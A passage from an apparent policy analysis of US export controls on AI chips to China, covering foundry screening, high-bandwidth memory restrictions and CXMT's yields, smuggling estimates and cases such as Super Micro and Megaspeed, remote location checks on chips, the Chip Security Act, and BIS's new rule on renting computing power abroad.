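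The approved list also removes the Entity List's weakness against newly registered companies. Under the present rule, a new designer in China or Singapore starts without access to advanced processes and has to qualify for it. In the earlier model's terms, a banned buyer gains much less from twenty attempts under twenty names.

Some front companies could still pass these checks. The Philippines, for example, is not on the list of restricted countries, so a designer there could presumably clear its chips by transistor count. A company in Japan or Germany could conceal its Chinese backers well enough to pass the headquarters test. BIS can add countries as it finds such cases, but it will usually find them after the foundry has shipped some wafers.

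TSMC can make a great many of those wafers before anyone notices. At about 50 good dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies take roughly 58,000 wafers. TSMC's original 7-nanometre process, at more than 100,000 wafers a month, could produce that many in under three weeks. If SMIC's 7-nanometre lines ran at their early 2026 rate and made nothing else, they would need four and a half months to make as many good dies at the lower defect density discussed earlier (0.14 per square centimetre), and 13 months at 0.3. SMIC also has to make phone chips and had less capacity in 2024, so the Sophgo order probably gave Huawei well over a year's supply, and possibly two.

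An error this serious justifies checks that would be excessive for an ordinary product. TechInsights discovered the diversion by buying and opening a finished processor, after TSMC's customer checks had failed. BIS could pay a laboratory to do the same with every new Chinese AI processor as soon as it goes on sale. Foundries could keep a record of each large die they make, so that a match could be traced within days. The programme would probably cost a few million dollars a year, whereas the wafers in the Sophgo case alone were worth $500 million.

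## Restricting memory and packaging

The dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) packaged with them to work as AI processors. TSMC does not sell HBM, and three companies outside China supply nearly all of it. Governments can therefore delay production of Chinese AI chips by restricting HBM, even after a foundry has made the logic dies.

### Why AI processors need it

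Nvidia's H100 can perform about 590 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte. When it generates text for a single user, it uses each one-byte weight in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Serving many users at once lets the chip do more operations each time it reads a weight, but it must also read a separate record of each user's conversation.

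In an ordinary computer, the memory chips sit on the circuit board and exchange data with the processor over relatively few wires. An HBM maker instead stacks 8 or 12 thinned memory dies and connects them through copper-filled holes in the silicon, called through-silicon vias. The stack then goes beside the logic die on the package's finely wired layer of silicon, called an interposer. The speed comes from the number of wires:

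bandwidth in gigabytes per second = data wires × gigabits per second on each wire / 8

HBM3E, the generation that accounts for most HBM revenue today, has 1,024 data wires per stack. Each wire carries 9.6 gigabits a second, so a stack delivers about 1,230 gigabytes a second.

SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Of the three, only Samsung also runs a leading-edge foundry. A company that designs its own AI chip therefore has to find both a foundry and a memory supplier. If it had a 14% chance of finding a willing supplier among three foundries and an independent 14% chance among three memory makers, its chance of getting both would be about 2%.

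### The December 2024 rule

Until December 2024, BIS had no general licence requirement for HBM sold to China on its own. It added one in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which also covers memory made in South Korea with American tools. The test is

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth / area of the stack or package

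and the limit is 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack covers roughly 120 square millimetres and scores about 10, while a package of phone memory scores well under 1. Every HBM stack in production at the time was over the limit. As with processors, BIS used density so that designers could not avoid the limit by fitting more, smaller stacks.

Officials apply a presumption of denial to export licenses for memory buyers headquartered in China, and a presumption of approval for most foreign companies operating there. Once the memory is in the same package as a processor, the ordinary chip thresholds apply instead. An exception allows American and allied companies to send the slowest memory stacks to packaging plants in China, provided they compare the number sent with the number returned. They must report any unexplained difference above 1%.

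The rule also changed which memory fabs count as advanced. The old definition was based on how fine a fab's circuit lines were, so a fab could stack dies without meeting it. The new definition also considers gigabits per square millimetre of footprint, which increase with each added layer. American toolmakers therefore need a licence to supply a Chinese fab that makes HBM, even if its lines are no finer than before.

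### Seven million stacks in a month

The rule took effect on 2 December, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the part on memory. The press had been predicting such a control for months. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks in total, 7 million of them in December. Stacks from other sources brought the total to 13 million. Samsung had won little business from Western AI chip designers, so it had more reason than its competitors to sell to Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei.

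Each Ascend 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks and lost a fifth of its chips in packaging. The stack counts below follow from those assumptions.

| Chips made from the stockpile | Number of chips | Stacks consumed |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B, late 2024 and 2025 | 300,000 | 1.5 million |
| Ascend 910C, late 2024 and 2025 | 610,000 | 6.1 million |
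| Ascend 910C, still possible in 2026 | 280,000 | 2.8 million |

The stockpile thus gave Huawei about two extra years. On the same assumptions, the stacks shipped in the final month were enough for 560,000 910Cs, which together would have about half the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 production. Requiring immediate compliance would have stopped those shipments, although some buyers would probably have ordered earlier if they had expected no grace period.

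The memory shortage did arrive. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei had enough logic dies for almost 1.5 million Ascends in 2025 but would ship only about 805,000 because it lacked memory. They also report that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. That request is consistent with the production figures, though Beijing could have had other reasons for it.

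Some restricted memory still leaks into China, but high prices make it an expensive way to build a data centre. A Shenzhen broker quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* said the price of an HBM3E stack had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. That is one trader's account, though The Standard also reports that memory from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. At $4,000 each, the four stacks in an Ascend 950DT would cost $16,000, most of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed for the whole processor.

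### How fast CXMT can replace imports

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in Hefei in 2016, is China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. It is the world's fourth-largest, with 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Most forecasts of China's HBM supply depend on how many of its wafers CXMT uses for HBM.

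The wafer figures below are SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses in its model. The other columns show what those wafers could produce if each memory die covers about 120 square millimetres, which gives about 66 eight-layer stacks per wafer before losses.

| End of year | Wafers a month for HBM | Stacks a month at 25% yield | Stacks a month at 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 80,000 | 230,000 |
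| 2026 | 30,000 | 500,000 | 1.4 million |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 900,000 | 2.5 million |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 1.7 million | 4.6 million |

The latest evidence on yields is from October 2026, when two people familiar with CXMT's plans told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Matching SK Hynix's yield would increase CXMT's usable output almost as much as tripling the number of wafers it processes.

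The gap may be smaller than it looks, because losses compound in a stack. If each layer and its connections work with probability s, a stack of n layers works with probability

sⁿ

An eight-layer stack yields 25% when s is 84%, and 70% when s is 96%. To make that improvement, CXMT would have to fix about three-quarters of the faults in each layer. That would take a lot of engineering but no new kind of machine. At 84% per layer, only one 12-layer stack in eight would work, which may be why Epoch AI expects this year's 950DTs to have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144.

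CXMT's total capacity is the least uncertain part of the forecast. The SemiAnalysis estimates imply about 500,000 DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2028, which agrees with a Morgan Stanley estimate in The Korea Times. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 490,000 only in 2030.

CXMT's HBM output is much less certain. In August 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a report that the company was already mass-producing HBM2, an older generation. More than two years later, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that the prospectus for CXMT's share sale lists no HBM project. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, CXMT has started trial production of HBM3E, which Alibaba's chip division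 and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon are testing. One of Reuters' sources said the samples performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation.

This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, will supply enough memory for 240,000 of Huawei's 950DT processors in 2026. That would take about 1.2 million stacks. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these processors, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, and Huawei has not named the supplier of their memory. Either CXMT is further along than it admits or, as seems more likely given the yields, many of those chips will arrive in 2027.

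### A processor with slower memory

Huawei has also designed around the shortage. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic but different memory. The 950DT has HBM that delivers 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, has 128 gigabytes of slower memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second. Epoch AI thinks this memory is close to the LPDDR used in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity.

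The 950PR is meant for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt. The chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so it reads each weight once for the whole batch. With one-byte weights, slow memory stops being the limit once the batch has more than

n = C / (2 × B)

tokens, where C is operations per second and B is bytes per second. For the 950PR, n is about 310, or a few paragraphs of text. Above that length it reads prompts about as fast as the 950DT.

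Generating the answer, called decoding, is different because each new token depends on the one before. With 70 gigabytes of weights, the 950PR can generate at most 23 tokens a second for one user, compared with 57 for the 950DT. An operator can use 950PRs to process the prompts and pass the results to 950DTs, but still needs HBM for the 950DTs. Models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer need more 950DTs.

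Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 show how much Huawei relies on the slower version. The last column is calculated from each chip's speed.

| Source of memory | Processor | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign stockpile, stretched by memory smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
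| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About 43% of the computing power is in chips poorly suited to generating text, and only about 14% relies on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are speculative. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, so they did not foresee that Huawei would build half its processors with it.

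Desperation is not the only reason to split the work this way. Nvidia sells a processor, the RTX Pro 6000, with similar arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. Huawei is also keeping the split in its next generation. The 960PR will have 2.4 terabytes a second and the 960DT 9.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*, so the slower version's bandwidth will fall from 40% of the faster one's to 25%.

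The 960DT will need 288 gigabytes of HBM, three times as much as the smaller 950DT, to do twice as much arithmetic. Huawei has brought the 960DT's launch forward to early 2027, but it has reportedly told customers that they must find the HBM themselves, so the earlier date may not mean that it has solved its memory problem.

### Whether packaging is a limit

An interposer usually has wiring but no transistors, so an older fab can make one. Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for designers around the world for decades, and JCET and Tongfu are now building capacity to stack HBM. Packaging equipment is also easier to buy than foundry equipment. According to Epoch AI, US controls cover the tools that fill vias with copper and some of the tools that etch them, but not the main tools for bonding, cutting and inspecting dies.

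Chinese packagers seem able to package as many chips as China's memory supply allows. Their main weakness is that failed packages waste memory. If a fifth of packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei lost about 2 million memory stacks from its stockpile this way, as many as Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in all of 2026.

Packaging could become a tighter limit by 2028. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the 970, while SMIC's transistor density will probably rise only about 20%. Most of the gain therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, which means a single packaging failure destroys more good silicon.

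Huawei may also use packaging to make up for weaker memory. It will present an HBM design with 4,096 data wires in February 2027, according to UA.News' *Huawei plans to unveil AI memory with a 4,096-bit interface*. To match the bandwidth of an HBM3E stack, each wire would need to carry only 2.4 gigabits a second, a speed that HBM2 already reached. But the packager would have to make four times as many data connections, and nobody outside Huawei knows whether it can do so economically.

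### How long the shortage could last

Equipment is the main thing governments can still restrict. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected BIS to add it to the Entity List that December, but BIS did not. Lam Research needs a licence to sell CXMT machines for etching vias, but Tokyo Electron does not. The MATCH Act names CXMT and would narrow that gap. It would restrict stacking less if CXMT sent its wafers to packagers the Act does not cover, so Patel and colleagues want controls on HBM tools to apply to all of China.

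High prices for ordinary memory are helping the control for now. CXMT made a net profit of 54.4 billion yuan on revenue of 118.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It gives up some of that profit with every wafer it moves to HBM, and about three-quarters of each HBM wafer is wasted at current yields. However, the same profits pay for new fabs, and Beijing can push CXMT to accept the lower profit from HBM.

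Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei can get from Chinese makers in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would meanwhile grow from 2.7 times to 9, so by 2028 Huawei's weaker logic chips would hold it back almost as much as its lack of memory. If CXMT's yields stay near 25%, the shortage could last to the end of the decade. But Washington could end it much sooner by granting Beijing's request to ease the memory controls in a trade deal, since Samsung showed in December 2024 how many HBM stacks it can ship in a month.

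## Tracking chips after sale and controlling rented computing

Controls on foundries and memory have little effect on where finished Nvidia processors end up. Server makers such as Super Micro and Dell build the processors into machines, which distributors and cloud companies in dozens of countries buy, resell or rent out. A government that monitors three foundries closely can still lose track of the chips within two or three sales.

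Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the chips came from "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). Being that far removed from the smuggling helps Nvidia legally, because an exporter's liability depends on what it knew. A Republican senator has therefore demanded the letters that would show what the Commerce Department told Nvidia about a suspect customer (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

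The resale trade inside China is fairly open because selling the chips there breaks no Chinese law. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising on online marketplaces, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Buyers may pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, similar to the premium Russian buyers have paid for ordinary electronics.

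### How many chips reached China

The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (median; 90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median is about a third of all the AI computing power in China at that time, and three-quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

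The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from indictments and press investigations of chips that left legitimate supply chains:

total smuggled = alleged chips × share that really arrived / share of smuggling that came to light

The allegations add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts them because most are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then assumes that about a quarter of smuggling has been detected, a rate it bases partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate of the total smuggled is 530,000, which implies that about 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. With the same 130,000, a detection rate of 10% would imply a total of 1.3 million, and a rate of 80% would imply about 160,000. Epoch AI gives the plausible range for this rate as 10% to 80% in its text but 10% to 60% in a note.

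The other calculation starts from the Chinese market:

total smuggled = number of vendors × chips per vendor / share of the trade that goes through vendors

Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 vendors each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips in 2024, and puts their share of the trade at about 82%. The middle of those ranges is roughly 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Adding the trade that bypasses vendors raises the total to 146,000. With 2025 included and chips converted to H100-equivalents, the same method gives a median of 700,000.

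Epoch AI borrowed the vendor method from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who had estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended their estimate to 2025. Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates is below, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
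|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | starts from CNAS | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since the later two build on the CNAS estimate. Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors.

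Epoch AI's range is also probably too narrow. Epoch AI averages random draws from its two calculations. This cancels out some of the error only if the errors are unrelated, but both calculations depend heavily on what the same few newspapers found. Epoch AI also says the true figure almost certainly exceeds 300,000, yet its diversion calculation allows for as few as 180,000. The evidence supports only the looser estimate that the figure is probably several hundred thousand.

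C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks, counted only chips named in documents. In Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China. At the average price in the procurement records, $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain about 450 chips.

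The two counts add up to about 500 chips, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's total. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, and they are of little use for judging its size. They are better evidence about the buyers, most of which had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Some officials may worry more about an institute that needs eight processors for a weapons laboratory than about a cloud company that buys thousands.

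### Super Micro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including one of its co-founders, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary that could neither store nor use so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment's only specific figure for servers reaching China is $510 million, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI counts the whole case as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, but its model can reduce that figure by up to half.

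The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia inventoried the company's sites and found the equivalent of 86,000. The remaining 50,000 may be in China, in storage or somewhere Nvidia did not look, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling.

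Even the company's purchases are uncertain. International Business Times UK's *Elizabeth Warren Takes Aim at NVIDIA Chief* describes a letter from two senators citing reports that the company bought nearly $12 billion of chips between March 2024 and June 2025. At the average price implied by Bloomberg's figures, that would be about 350,000 processors.

Officials acted slowly against Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police that June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list the same month, after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, after Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive had made the case a national scandal. The listing also covers six other entities in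 Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

By then Nvidia had refused to sell to Megaspeed for 17 months, so the listing mainly affects other suppliers. McGuire, the former White House official, pointed out that the listing omits the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. BIS replied that its rules already cover every advanced AI chip shipped abroad, wherever it was made.

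If the allegations are broadly right, a few very large customers move far more chips than the many small traders. This fits the earlier calculation that a buyer would need about 100 deliveries of 200 chips to fill one large cluster. BIS could therefore focus on the largest buyers, since few companies order $1 billion of servers. But large schemes are easier for reporters and prosecutors to discover, so they probably make up a smaller share of all smuggling than of known smuggling.

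### Finding missing chips

Once an inspector is inside a data centre, detecting a large diversion takes little work. Nvidia records the serial number of every processor it sells. If a share f of a site's processors has gone and the inspector asks to see n of them, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 37% of the chips were missing, as Bloomberg's figures suggest for Megaspeed, an inspector who checked ten would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If 5% were missing, the inspector would need to check about 60 for a 95% chance, which two people could do in a day.

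Getting inside a building at the right time is much harder. BIS has no right to enter one in Malaysia or Singapore without the local government's help. An inspection also proves only that the chips were there that day. Nvidia staff inspected one $120 million order, because of its size, to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly, but Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

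BIS therefore relies heavily on employees of the companies involved. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10% to 30% of any fine their information brings in, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. On a penalty the size of Applied Materials' $252 million, an informant could receive $25 million to $76 million. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and the fines would pay for the programme. The House has not yet voted on the bill. The bill seems well suited to cases like the one against Super Micro, in which prosecutors say employees arranged the sales and other staff could have noticed.

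### Locating a chip by the delay of its signal

Officials could also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. The server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

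Here t is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, p is the shortest time in which the chip can produce its signature, and v is the speed of the signal. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each extra millisecond of delay means the chip could be up to 100 kilometres farther away.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a reply after 10 milliseconds, not counting the time for the signature. The chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. Even over a direct radio link at the speed of light, it would take 13 milliseconds. A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is not in China.

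A slow reply proves much less. Cables rarely follow a straight line and busy networks add delay, so a chip in Malaysia might take 25 milliseconds to answer the same server. The owner can add delay but cannot remove it. The test can therefore show that an honest operator with a good connection is complying, but it cannot prove a violation, so officials would have to investigate slow replies by other means.

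Accuracy also depends on having a server close by. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to receive a chip's reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip was not in China. An error of one millisecond in the signing time would by itself put the distance estimate off by 100 kilometres. Regulators could rely on response times in Singapore or Brazil, but near the Chinese border they would need inspections as well.

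The test also needs a working connection. A chip that stops responding may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or in a data centre that bars outside connections for security. The proof fails if someone extracts the signing key from the chip. Even a perfect location check does not show who is using the chip, because a customer in Beijing can run programs on a chip in Johor.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool collects operating data from servers and uses communication delays to check whether processors are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI processors) outside the United States. It will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas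 now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers that refuse.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool can cryptographically confirm a processor's identity for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but not for the older Hopper chips. For Hopper chips, Nvidia has to trust data from a server that the customer controls. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper chips made up about 83% of smuggled chips in 2024 and around half in 2025.

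Coverage is also small so far. Fleet Intelligence runs on more than 100,000 processors, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s this year. Epoch AI counts each Blackwell processor as about 2.5 H100s, so even if Nvidia shipped only Blackwells, it would ship about 9 million, and the tool would cover about 1% of this year's sales.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. The bill, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026, days after the Super Micro charges. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced processors sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

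Inspections, written statements from companies or location signals could each satisfy the bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version requires neither tracking technology nor a remote off switch, accepts some existing business practices, and lets the department waive parts of the rules if they would harm American competitiveness.

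The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could of course do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Nvidia has since decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory, which weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. "Untested" is still partly fair, since nobody has published results from a large trial in which owners tried to deceive the system.

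How much the law achieves will depend on which mechanism officials choose. A written statement from the owner would add little, because someone willing to smuggle a chip is also willing to sign a false form. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text provides for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can prepare for the audit, and the sampling calculation above then no longer applies. The best combination would probably be a delay test for every new chip that is online and an unannounced visit wherever a group of chips stops responding.

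By 5 December 2026 congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence bill, alongside the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, but it was not yet law. If it becomes law in late December and officials use the full year, exporters will not have to comply until the end of 2027. The March text applies to chips exported, re-exported or transferred after the requirement begins, so it would not cover millions of processors already installed abroad unless they were later re-exported or transferred.

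### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent processors in another country instead of smuggling them. According to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips after BIS restricted chip sales to China. National Law Review attributes much of this to data centres that served Chinese customers. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude all of this rented computing power.

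The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 ended the general freedom to rent computing power. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP is the measure of computing power used in the chip thresholds. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. The limit equals about 760 H100s or 222 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Three of Nvidia's 72-processor B300 racks total 11.7 million TPP, just under the limit.

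BIS chose a limit low enough to make large-scale training slow. A job that takes 20,000 H100s a month would take 760 of them more than two years. The limit still allows research, training small models and running trained ones.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing one large system among several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centres" together. Holland & Knight describes these as separate sites networked to work as a single pool. The examples below use H100s, each with a TPP of about 15,800.

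| What Chinese companies rent | TPP | Does the end-use rule require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s at one site | 11.1 million | No |
| 300 at each of three sites with no shared workloads | 4.7 million per site | No |
| 300 at each of three linked sites | 14.2 million in total | Yes |
| 500 each for two Chinese companies at one site | 7.9 million per company, 15.8 million in total | Probably |
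| 900 at one site, used only to recommend products or posts | 14.2 million | No, if the operator files a report |

In the fourth example, the answer depends on whether BIS counts each customer separately. National Law Review describes the threshold as access for "a company", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies" and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest. Adding the customers together is the safer reading, because BIS's stated concern is the total that a data centre supplies. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and how to calculate the total before the comment period closes in January.

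The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a German data centre bought its processors for local customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, its owner now needs a licence for that change of use. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is unclear which existing contracts qualify for the grace period.

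The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if no Chinese company will use the chips. Officials will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Recipients with an American parent company need no licence in the first five countries, provided the exporter reports each month which chips it shipped, how many, to whom and where. These reports will give inspectors the list of chips they need for a random check.

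### What depends on the operator's word

Outsiders can confirm some facts about a data centre without trusting its owner. Customs records show what it imported, inspectors can check serial numbers, and delay tests can show that newer chips are not in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will also require data centres to disclose their processor imports and power use. Comparing the two could reveal discrepancies, such as a site that declares 50,000 processors but draws enough power for only 30,000.

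The evidence of who rents the chips is in contracts, payment records and scheduling logs that the data centre's operator keeps. Power use does not identify the renter. At about 1.25 kilowatts each with their servers, 760 H100s draw about 1 megawatt, or 1% of the load of a 100-megawatt data centre, and the power bill will look the same whether a bank in Jakarta or an AI company in Hangzhou is using them.

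BIS therefore requires exporters to obtain, before shipping, records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. According to Holland & Knight, if the data centre will not supply enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. This gives Nvidia and the server makers a strong reason to refuse to sell to secretive data centres. The rule works because data centres cannot easily buy these products elsewhere, so the chokepoint also gives BIS some control over rented computing.

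Each intermediary weakens the checks. A cloud company in Singapore may rent to a software firm in Japan, which trains a model for a client in China. The rule covers this arrangement if the exporter had reason to know of it, but the cloud company sees only a Japanese customer. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will need information about their customers' customers that existing contracts may not entitle them to demand.

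The limit also applies separately to each data centre or linked group, and an operator does not know what the same customer rents from other companies. Separate sites are poorly suited to training one large model together, but they can run copies of a finished model for millions of users. To spot a customer near the limit in many places, BIS would have to collect and compare customer lists from all the operators. The monthly reports would not reveal such a customer because they cover chip shipments.

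The exemption for recommendation systems is especially hard to check. It covers software used only to rank or suggest products and content, which online shops and social media companies run on a very large scale, but the same processors could train a language model at night. An operator could compare the pattern of computation with that of a typical recommendation system. Without that comparison, BIS will have little evidence beyond the company's filing.

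BIS's authority over rentals can also be challenged. The agency now says that some rentals were already illegal under its October 2023 rule, for example if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre's chips, and it advises companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the remote-access rule. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act also covers remote access, which would give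 the policy a firmer legal basis.

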